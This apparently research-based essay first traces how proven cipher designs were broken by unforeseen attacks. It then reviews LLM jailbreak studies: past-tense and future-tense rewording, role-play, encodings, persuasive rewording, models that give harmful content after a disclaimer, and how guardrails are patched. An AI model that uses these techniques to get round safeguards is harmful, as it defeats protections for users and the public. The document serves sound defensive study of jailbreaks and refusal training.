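Another of Knudsen's findings proved more important later. The redesign aimed to prevent the four S-boxes from all outputting zero at once, which mattered when LOKI was used to build hash functions. Any round function that meets this aim has at least one output it cannot produce. Knudsen searched exhaustively and found about 1.6 billion impossible outputs, or 38% of the total. He wrote that he had found no way to exploit this. In 1997, Rijmen and colleagues published an attack that exploits this kind of gap, and they named LOKI91 and CAST as ciphers it applies to.

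### Two ciphers with proofs

CAST, DES and LOKI91 had design criteria or partial bounds to support them. Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen built a cipher that they could prove was resistant to differential cryptanalysis. Its round function is based on computing $x^3$, where $x$ is a string of bits treated as an element of a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Addition in this field is XOR. Cubing spreads differences almost as evenly as any function can, so six rounds were enough for the proof.

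Knudsen then helped to break it. In *The Interpolation Attack on Block Ciphers*, Jakobsen and Knudsen exploit the algebraic simplicity of cubing, which makes each output bit of the round function a polynomial of degree 2 in the input bits. If the attacker keeps one half of the plaintext fixed, the relevant bits just before the last round are polynomials of degree at most 8 in the other half. The XOR of such a polynomial over all 512 settings of nine input bits is always zero. The attacker therefore encrypts 512 suitable plaintexts, guesses the last round key, undoes the last round and checks whether the results XOR to zero. This takes on the order of 2<sup>41</sup> encryptions' worth of time. Jakobsen and Knudsen ran the attack, and it recovered the last round key as predicted.

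This technique is a higher-order differential attack, which compares whole sets of plaintexts instead of pairs. The proof concerned pairs and remained correct.

The example in the 1998 survey is a close variant of the same cipher that uses cubing without the small adjustments to the length of its input and output. It is also secure against ordinary differential attacks. The whole cipher is a polynomial over the finite field, with coefficients that depend on the key. Just as two points determine a straight line, $d + 1$ points determine a polynomial of degree $d$. For six rounds with half the plaintext fixed, the polynomial before the last round has a degree of at most 27, because three of the rounds each multiply the degree by 3. An attacker can therefore guess the last round key, determine the polynomial from 28 plaintexts, and use a 29th to check the guess. The attack takes about 2<sup>36</sup>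 encryptions on average.

Extra rounds gave this variant surprisingly little protection. Jakobsen and Knudsen could attack versions with up to 32 rounds by working with polynomials from both ends of the cipher, using about 2<sup>32</sup> chosen plaintexts and less than 2<sup>64</sup> time. They also broke five rounds of a slightly altered version of SHARK, a six-round cipher that Rijmen, Daemen, Preneel and others had designed. Rijmen and Preneel therefore had a reason from their own work to be cautious.

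Serge Vaudenay's cipher COCONUT98 shows how a bound can be true and still misleading. The cipher has four Feistel rounds, a decorrelation module, and four more Feistel rounds. The module multiplies and adds secret values, which makes it practically impossible to predict how a difference will pass through it. Vaudenay proved that no differential trail through the full cipher has a probability much above 2<sup>-64</sup>.

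Designers commonly inferred from such a bound $p$ that any differential attack would need at least $1/p$ texts. In *The Boomerang Attack*, Wagner called this a folk theorem and showed it was wrong. The four rounds on either side of the module have trails with probability about 2<sup>-4</sup>, and his attack uses these short trails without joining them into a long one.

The attacker encrypts two plaintexts $P$ and $P'$ with a chosen difference $\Delta$, XORs another chosen difference into both ciphertexts, and asks for the decryptions $Q$ and $Q'$. Let $a$, $a'$, $b$ and $b'$ be the values of the four texts halfway through the cipher. If the trails hold, $a$ and $a'$ differ by some $\Delta^*$, while $a$ and $b$ differ by the same $\nabla^*$ as $a'$ and $b'$. It follows that

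$$b \oplus b' = (a \oplus a') \oplus (a \oplus b) \oplus (a' \oplus b') = \Delta^* \oplus \nabla^* \oplus \nabla^* = \Delta^*.$$

The difference $\Delta^*$ has reappeared between $b$ and $b'$, and running the first half of the cipher backwards may turn it into $\Delta$ again. The decorrelation module doesn't prevent this, because for a fixed key it changes a given difference in a fixed way. The attacker doesn't know the resulting difference, but it is the same for both pairs, so it cancels.

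About one attempt in 950 succeeds in a form the attacker can use. Recovering the full key takes around 2<sup>16</sup> chosen texts and work comparable to 2<sup>38</sup> encryptions, against a conjectured security level of 2<sup>64</sup>. The attacker needs to obtain decryptions as well as encryptions, which not every setting allows.

Wagner did not dismiss the method behind the proof. Without the module, an ordinary differential attack would have needed only about 2<sup>8</sup> chosen texts, so the module had roughly squared the number needed to break the cipher. He suggested using such a module in every round, or putting many more Feistel rounds on either side of the module. His assessment fits the survey's description of a first step in the right direction fairly well.

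### SQUARE and the hidden trapdoors

The Leuven cryptographers caught one such problem before publication. *The Block Cipher SQUARE*, by Daemen, Knudsen and Rijmen, describes a forerunner of AES with the same kind of guarantee against differential trails over four rounds, and a similar one against linear trails. On that basis, six rounds seemed sufficient. The designers then found the Square attack, which in theory breaks six rounds with 2<sup>32</sup> chosen plaintexts and 2<sup>72</sup> work, so they needed at least seven rounds and settled on eight.

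Daemen and colleagues had also adjusted the S-box to prevent interpolation attacks, by ensuring that it had no simple algebraic description. Their cipher had defences against three known attacks and still needed more rounds because of a fourth. In this case, though, the process worked as it should, because the people who proposed the cipher helped to attack it and published the stronger version.

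A different kind of claim by Rijmen and Preneel held up less well. Their paper *A Family of Trapdoor Ciphers* showed how a dishonest designer could build a hidden weakness into a cipher. The S-boxes look random, but a certain XOR of their output bits is almost always zero. Anyone who knows which bits to combine can recover key bits by linear cryptanalysis. They considered an exhaustive search for the combination and some methods based on solving linear equations, and concluded that nobody could find it if the S-boxes were large enough.

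Wu, Bao and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of Rijmen-Preneel Trapdoor Ciphers*, found the trapdoor easily. For example, if the S-boxes have 64 output bits and a hidden relation that holds for 31 out of 32 entries, an attacker can pick 64 entries at random, assume that the relation holds for all of them, and solve the resulting equations. The assumption is correct about 13% of the time, so the chance that it is correct at least once in 32 attempts is 98.9%. The 1998 survey, which warned about attacks that nobody has thought of, still described the trapdoor as undetectable.

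### Are the failures typical?

Strictly speaking, one example is enough to support the warning, and the Nyberg-Knudsen cipher is one. It is harder to tell from a list of failures how often such ciphers fail, and how badly.

The list is certainly selective, because six months of failed attempts to break a cipher usually don't produce a publishable paper. Preneel and colleagues pointed out another bias, that cryptanalysts choose ciphers that are famous or look easy to break. They thought that none of the designs then in use, apart from DES, had received more than one person-year of thorough scrutiny, compared with the 17 person-years spent on designing DES alone. A cipher without published attacks might therefore be strong, or it might have attracted nobody's interest.

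The cases also differ greatly in severity. Only the Nyberg-Knudsen ciphers and COCONUT98 were broken completely and with little effort, and both were new designs meant to demonstrate methods of proof. DES and LOKI91 lost part of their theoretical strength. The attacks on CAST and SQUARE worked on six rounds, and led to design advice for CAST and more rounds for SQUARE.

Some ciphers with similar protection did much better. Matsui built on the ideas of Nyberg and Knudsen to design MISTY1 with a proof of resistance to both differential and linear cryptanalysis, and it had no known break for nearly two decades. In 2015 Yosuke Todo broke all eight rounds in theory with an attack developed from the one on SQUARE, but his attack needed almost every possible plaintext. The survey's warning covers this sort of failure, but the break came late and did no practical harm.

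IDEA is a more encouraging case. Its designers, Xuejia Lai and James Massey, changed an earlier version after differential cryptanalysis was published. According to Kelsey and colleagues, cryptanalysts then attacked IDEA with several different techniques, and by 1999 the best attack had reached 4.5 of its 8.5 rounds. IDEA had been adapted to a known attack, and it held up against unfamiliar ones for most of a decade.

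The record supports the warning as Preneel and colleagues worded it, but not the stronger claim that a cipher hardened against known attacks will probably be broken by the next one. Nobody has a complete count of the ciphers and the attempts to break them, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

### Rounds in reserve

If designers cannot foresee the next attack, they can at least leave room for it. The security margin is the gap between the number of rounds in a cipher and the number that the best published attack can break. Kelsey and colleagues argued for a large margin while NIST was choosing among the five finalists for AES. They based the argument on how attacks on three respected ciphers had developed:

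| Cipher | What the figures measure | Best published attack |
|---|---|---|
| DES | Complexity of the attack | 2<sup>56.6</sup> in 1987, 2<sup>47</sup> in 1990, 2<sup>43</sup> in 1993 |
| IDEA | Rounds broken, out of 8.5 | 2 in 1993, 3.5 in 1997, 4.5 in 1999 |
| RC5 with 12 rounds | Chosen plaintexts | 2<sup>62</sup> in 1995, 2<sup>53</sup> in 1996 |

Ronald Rivest, who designed RC5, originally thought that 12 rounds might be enough, but the recommendation soon rose to 16. The three results on IDEA used different techniques and did not build on one another. Kelsey and colleagues quoted a saying from the US National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." AES might have to protect data for forty years, and the candidate ciphers had been public for less than two years.

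Knudsen had proposed to NIST that a cipher should have twice the largest number of rounds that anyone could break faster than exhaustive search. Kelsey and colleagues agreed, but wondered whether even doubling was enough. At the time, the Square attack could break six rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key. Lucks's *Attacking Seven Rounds of Rijndael under 192-bit and 256-bit Keys* extended the attack by one round for the longer keys, using minor weaknesses in how the cipher derives its round keys. Knudsen's rule would therefore have required 12 rounds for the shortest key and 14 for the other two. NIST kept the designers' figures of 10, 12 and 14, so only the version with the longest key met the rule.

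Even the smaller margin was enough for a long time. Two decades after NIST's decision, the best attacks that saved substantial work on the 128-bit version, in the usual setting with a single secret key, had reached seven of the ten rounds, one more than in 1999.

Two theoretical results qualify this. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked the full versions with longer keys, but their attack requires encryptions under several secret keys that are related in a way the attacker knows. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a way to search for a 128-bit key with about 2<sup>126</sup> work. By the strict definition this breaks the full cipher, although it is only about four times faster than trying every key.

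AES is the strongest evidence that designers can prepare for attacks they have not seen. Its resistance to such attacks owes much to its four spare rounds, as well as to the proof about differential trails.

A margin of this kind helps only if each extra round makes the unknown attack much harder. Judging by the published attacks, this has been true of AES. It was much less true of FEAL and of the cubing cipher that Jakobsen and Knudsen attacked at 32 rounds. The round function in both ciphers was too simple, and doubling the number of rounds that known attacks could break would still not have stopped the next attack.

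## Does refusal training hold when a harmful request is worded in a new way?

Refusal training can carry over to wordings far from its examples. Models trained to refuse in English, for instance, tend to refuse in other languages too. But in 2024, two researchers at EPFL in Switzerland found that a much smaller change, putting a request in the past tense instead of the present, often got harmful answers from the leading models of the time.

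### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, started with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud and malware. They used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to reword each request as a question about the past in up to 20 different ways. They sent these questions to eight models and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the answers was harmful. Three automatic judges scored the answers: GPT-4, the open model Llama 3 70B, and a simple rule-based check.

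| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama 3 judge | Past tense, rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% |
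| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% |

R2D2 is the closest counterpart to a cipher hardened against one attack. Its developers had trained it against GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request. Putting requests in the past tense still succeeded 98% of the time. But R2D2 was already weak, giving harmful answers to 23% of the direct requests.

A comparison between two OpenAI models is more informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried GCG strings from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. According to the Llama 3 judge, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o, while the past-tense wording succeeded on 47% and 65% respectively. One would expect this result if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o against known attacks, but it isn't proof. The strings had been optimised on a different model and may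 simply have transferred less well to GPT-4o.

Past-tense rewording worked best on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that are recognisably harmful in any tense. GPT-4o was also vulnerable to the future tense, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was vulnerable mainly to the past tense. By the GPT-4 judge, the future tense succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% of requests to Claude, compared with 88% and 53% for the past tense.

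### How far to trust the 88%

Allowing 20 attempts inflates the figure. A single rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% for direct requests. Repetition alone cannot explain the gap, because if a direct request has a 1% chance of success on average, 20 tries would succeed at least once for at most about 18% of requests.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has a 33% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 20. Scores depend on the choice of judge, too. The Llama 3 judge, whose instructions required specific harmful details, gave every model a lower score than the GPT-4 judge did, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than half the GPT-4 judge's score. The rule-based check was the least reliable. It counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while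 the GPT-4 judge counted 1%.

A harder objection is that a question about the past may get only a historical answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised this themselves when they tested o1-mini and o1-preview, early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. The success rate was 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview according to the GPT-4 judge, and 50% for both according to the Llama 3 judge. Many of the answers were of limited use to an attacker. Some explained in general terms how to write a certain kind of article but did not supply it. The researchers concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common.

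The o1 models also had a filter that screened incoming requests. It blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so the change of tense weakened the filter as well as the models' own refusals.

### Training on the missing wording

The researchers then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests, paired each with a refusal, and mixed them with varying numbers of ordinary conversations. They tested the retrained models on the other 50 harmful requests, and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

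| Refusals in the training mix | Attack success, GPT-4 judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 5% refusals in the training mix, the attack failed on every unseen request, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The mix with the fewest refusals was arguably a better compromise. It cut successful attacks by about two-thirds while raising over-refusal by three percentage points, and it did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B, which had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that more training data would improve the trade-off.

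The model evidently learned something general, because it refused past-tense requests on subjects that the new training had not covered. But the test requests were reworded by the same process as the training examples. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can fix this weakness once somebody has found it, but not whether the fix helps with any other wording.

### Two explanations from 2023

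Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had already proposed two reasons why safety training fails. They call one competing objectives. Developers train a model to produce plausible text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. One such attack added instructions that made an ordinary refusal hard to give, and it succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-4. When the researchers reversed the instructions to encourage a refusal, the attack succeeded on none. It therefore depended on the content of the instructions, not merely on the extra text around the request.

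The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model can understand inputs for which it has never seen a refusal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the relatively small amount of safety data, which makes a model prone to overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion placed the past-tense attack in this category. Their repair supports this, because adding examples of refusals to past-tense requests fixed the problem, as expected if the model lacked only those examples.

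If this account is right, training a model against one family of attacks will leave it vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues found this in Claude v1.3, an early model that the AI company Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. A popular role-play jailbreak that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 never succeeded on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same format, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the format as much as the harm. But a different attack succeeded on 84% of the 32 test requests, and for each request, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. The requests came from the companies' own safety testing, so the developers already knew about this kind of harm.

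It also predicts that a more capable model may have new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely understand requests written in a common computer encoding. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to about a third. Wei and colleagues concluded that building larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, unless developers extended safety training to cover each new ability.

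More recent results fit this fairly well. *JailMeter* (2026) re-scored 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, using a judge that counts a jailbreak as successful only if the harmful content is concrete and complete. The jailbreaks were generally less successful on newer models, so developers had made progress. But some smaller models resisted better than larger ones because they could not follow the jailbreaks' complicated instructions.

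The account explains failures afterwards better than it predicts which wordings will cause them. For example, it gives no reason to expect refusal to carry over from English to other languages but not from the present tense to the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to keep different tenses apart, though they did not test this. The evidence from Wei and colleagues is indirect, because they had no access to the commercial models' training data.

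### The same rewording a year later

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) used 60 prohibited questions and about 20 jailbreak variations of each. One variation put the question in the past tense, a technique that had been public for a year.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the variations, and several older techniques, including well-known role-play jailbreaks, had largely stopped working. The past-tense wording worked best on these two models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, complied much more consistently. The weakness therefore persisted in some models after it was published but shrank in others.

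OpenAI warned against reading much into the scores. Manual review showed that most of the apparent gap between the two Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from errors by the automatic grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. Also, when the testers translated requests into languages with little training data, the Claude models sometimes gave no harmful answer only because they had not understood the question.

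The published examples of past-tense "successes" vary widely in seriousness. In one, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered a question about how people promoted racism in the past by listing segregation laws, propaganda and discriminatory lending, much of which could appear in a history textbook. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini described in detail how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors, and a dishonest owner could have used the answer immediately.

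### When new wording changes the request

Rewording a request can also change what it asks for. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides evidence on the difference between rewordings that do this and those that don't. The door-in-the-face technique comes from social psychology and relies on people being more likely to grant a small request just after refusing a larger one. In the original 1975 field experiment, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%.

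Jordan tested whether nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answer a request differently after refusing a more extreme version of it, starting with 60 mild requests for a critical opinion about some kind of institution. Claude Opus 5 gave the opinion 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after a refusal. But the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 58.8% to 43.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

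The technique did not carry over to prompts from public safety benchmarks. Jordan tested six of the models on prompts that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which should be the easiest refusals to shift. No model became significantly more compliant. The largest gain was 4 percentage points, and Opus 5, whose compliance had risen most on the opinion requests, became 13.3 points less compliant. A persuasion technique that works on one model and one kind of request may fail or backfire on others.

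Changing what the prompt asked for had a far larger effect. Most of the benchmark refusals involved requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan rewrote 265 of these prompts to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The model answered 263 of them on all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, it would have done so for about 29.

This result suggests that these models' responses depend heavily on what an answer would give the user, but the 99% figure is not a jailbreak rate. An explanation is different from what the original prompts requested and is usually safer to provide. The rewritten prompts also came only from harmless and controversial requests, with the clearly harmful ones left out. Jordan notes that the experiment lacked a control in which the wording changed but the thing requested stayed the same.

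That offers another way to read the past-tense results. Turning a request for instructions into a question about history also changes what it asks for, and a model may be right to treat it differently. The failure is then that the answer includes more detail than a history lesson needs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw something like this in the o1 models, whose reasoning summaries included a warning that a request might be harmful before the models answered it as history. On this reading, the remedy is to train models to limit the detail in their answers, since refusing questions about the past would block many legitimate ones.

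### Results from 2026

Current models resist fixed, well-known jailbreaks very well. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks used ready-made templates, including encodings and role-play. In another, an attacking model reworded each request once in a persuasive way, without seeing the target's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

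| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One persuasive rewording, empty replies excluded | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

On Opus 4.8, a persuasive rewording was about 18 times as likely to succeed as a template, which fits the cipher designers' warning. Both success rates are still low, and well below those in the past-tense study. The two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

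Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the most vulnerable to persuasion. Franco used a different attacking model against it, which may account for some of the increase, and is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. In Anthropic's own tests, the related model Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But it found that another new Claude model, Opus 5, kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests while rarely refusing harmless ones.

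The table's last row matters because an empty reply cannot contain a harmful answer. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of prompts across the persuasion test and a separate search-based test, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Some of these empty replies may have come from a filter rather than the model's training. The models still differ on persuasive rewordings when empty replies are excluded.

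Franco also read a sample of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. In about a fifth of them, the model began with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases, or read only the opening lines, would have counted these responses as safe.

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant as its predecessors to attackers who adjust their requests over several turns, though it described the results as directional rather than definitive. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), outside researchers found that four older attacks on the same model succeeded on none of 50 harmful requests, while a new one succeeded on 38%.

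OpenAI used new training techniques aimed at jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reported that, in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did not refuse about one request in twelve, before any screening by a separate classifier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests of whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples. Attacking models wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra had high refusal rates across the set. The comparison with earlier models somewhat favours Astra, because the attackers had designed the prompts to work on those models. Astra also did better than its predecessors in a separate test, where the attackers could adapt over several turns and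 were, according to OpenAI, quite different from those used in training. OpenAI was testing its own model, but these results are better evidence of generalisation than a high score on familiar jailbreaks, because the tests included attackers that Astra had not been trained against.

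## When a known jailbreak is patched, does the patch stop others?

A patch usually stops other versions of the jailbreak that prompted it. The evidence is mixed on whether it also stops jailbreaks from other families. A Chinese company updated its guardrail six times in the spring of 2026, and each update did little against threats the company had not yet dealt with. But a defence published in November 2026 rejected most attacks of several kinds after training on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak.

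### How developers make a patch

Developers first collect examples of a jailbreak that worked, from monitoring, outside researchers or their own testers. They usually have too few examples to train on, so they have a language model generate variants that keep the technique but change the harmful request. They then mix the variants with harmless prompts and retrain either the model, as in the past-tense repair, or its guardrail. A guardrail is often much smaller than the model it protects, so retraining it takes less compute.

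To limit over-refusal, developers write some of the harmless prompts in the same style as the jailbreak. After retraining, they check how many harmless requests the system refuses.

Whether a patched model still appears to answer harmless requests depends on which requests are tested. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a usable answer to a harmful prompt. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless prompts, five that copied the original's structure and five that reused its alarming words. A good patch should make the model refuse the harmful variants and answer the harmless prompts.

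Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that patch a model by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. Some patches that blocked the harmful variants well also made the model refuse many of the harmless neighbours. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, sometimes hardly changed, so a developer who relied on the exam would have missed these refusals.

### One example of each jailbreak

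Attackers have publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, instead of trying to build a defence that resists everything.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six attack families, including encoding and multi-turn attacks. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a guardrail that screened incoming prompts. For each family, a language model generated 1,000 attempted variants of the observed jailbreaks, aimed at different harmful requests. They compared five ways of using this material, and retraining the guardrail worked best.

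With just one observed example from each family, the retrained guardrail cut the success rate of further attacks from those families by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each family, such as attacks using an encoding that was missing from the training examples. The success rate of the altered versions fell by a factor of more than 15.

Every altered version that Peng and colleagues tested belonged to a family of attacks that the guardrail had already seen. They call these versions "out-of-distribution", but only the wordings were new. Because the experiment held out no family, it cannot show whether a patch for encoding would also stop role-play.

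When Peng and colleagues retrained the guardrail on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. When they added 1,000 generated variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%, even though many of the variants did not reproduce the original jailbreak faithfully. The researchers repeated the observed examples when they had no variants, which kept the training sets the same size, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra data.

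In another of the five methods, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, and the system blocked any prompt that fitted a pattern. With one example per family, this cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold. It lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the retrained guardrail did, as expected of a filter that depends on the exact text.

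The retrained guardrail blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The test may understate the increase, because its harmless prompts came from the same collection of user conversations as those in the training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that retraining had probably tuned the guardrail to that collection.

They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. A fast patch then limits the damage if each harmful answer does little harm by itself, but it is much less useful if a single answer could cause a disaster.

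Later systems automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that flags prompts unlike its training data as possible new jailbreaks and then trains on them. The guardrail reached its best performance on a new jailbreak after a median of two training steps, though one jailbreak took 38. It still classified familiar prompts well after this training.

### Six updates to a guardrail in use

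The best public record of repeated patching comes from Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen that sells a guardrail to businesses. The guardrail is a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed it from the version deployed on 30 March 2026 through six updates by June.

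For each update, Sangfor's security staff confirmed that a threat was getting past the guardrail and supplied at least 30 examples. Language models then generated about 4,000 new conversations, half of them harmless. The system kept every conversation that the current guardrail misjudged or was unsure about, plus a sample of the rest, and trained the next version on these and all the earlier data. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's older manual process.

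Three of the updates dealt with jailbreak families: rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play, and obfuscation with mathematical symbols. The other three dealt with kinds of content the guardrail's training had not covered: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

Ming and colleagues scored each version by F1, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of blocked conversations that really are harmful, and recall $R$ is the share of harmful conversations that the guardrail blocks:

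$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A high F1 score therefore requires a guardrail to catch most harmful conversations without blocking many harmless ones. The table lists the threats in the order of their updates.

| Threat | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
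| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The updates carried over only slightly to other threats. For the five threats addressed later, the earlier updates for other threats raised the score by about 7 points on average, and each threat's own update then raised it by about 36.

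The three content threats make carry-over look harder than it might be for jailbreaks alone. A guardrail can't be expected to block false territorial claims until someone adds a rule against them, so these updates added new rules as well as recognition of new disguises. But updates for one jailbreak family did little against other families either. The classical Chinese update raised the role-play score from 84.1 to 86.8 and slightly lowered the score on mathematical symbols, while the role-play update raised the mathematical symbols score by only 2 points.

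During the role-play update, an additional stage of reinforcement learning improved the guardrail on all five threats covered so far. It also lowered the score on mathematical symbols, a threat the guardrail had not yet been trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. The guardrail seems to have become more specialised in known threats at the expense of an unknown one. But this is a single comparison, and when Ming and colleagues used the same stage in the first update, the score on dangerous safety advice rose by 2 points.

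The patches worked well against unseen attacks from the same family. Ming and colleagues reproduced a published attack from each of the three jailbreak families, without using any of these attacks in training. The three test sets contain only harmful prompts, so precision is 100% and the share of attacks blocked can be calculated from the F1 score. Each family's guardrail update raised that share, from about 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 80% to 96% for role-play, and from 63% to 86% for mathematical symbols.

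The updates caused few regressions. Once the guardrail had an update for a threat, its score on that threat never fell by more than 1.5 points. The final version did better than the original on five of six general safety benchmarks and lost about a quarter of a point on the sixth. One benchmark score dropped by 4 points after the gambling update but recovered later. Ming and colleagues trained every version from the same starting model on all the accumulated data, so each version was trained on the old threats again, and the effects of a failed update did not carry over to the next version.

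The low starting scores exaggerate how badly the original version performed in ordinary use, because Ming and colleagues drew the test conversations partly from its mistakes. Its low score on role-play came mainly from overblocking, since it blocked 97% of the harmful prompts in the test but also 67% of the harmless ones. The patch for role-play mainly taught it to stop blocking harmless stories. On gambling, the original version had the opposite problem and blocked only 43% of the harmful prompts.

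Ming and colleagues tested *AdaptiveGuard* for comparison, and it did well on the three jailbreak families but scored only 18.8 on false territorial claims. Its detector flagged none of these claims because they read like ordinary statements, so the guardrail never trained on them. Sangfor's detector compares meaning instead of style, but people still have to confirm that a cluster of unusual conversations is a threat.

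Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that came up in those months. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the language models that generated the training examples were weak in that language. The company's staff had to take over.

### Two tests that seem to disagree

Sangfor's guardrail needed a separate update for nearly every threat. Two other recent studies give very different impressions of how well a defence stops attacks it wasn't trained on.

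Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggested that the guardrails' developers might have trained them on the public prompts, which would make those prompts a poor test, but noted that the results could not prove this.

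The two percentages are not directly comparable, because they count correct decisions on harmful and harmless prompts together. Of the public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, although it had behaved identically on both. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to work out roughly how many harmful prompts each guardrail blocked:

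| Guardrail | Correct, public set | Correct, new set | Harmful prompts blocked, public set | Harmful prompts blocked, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
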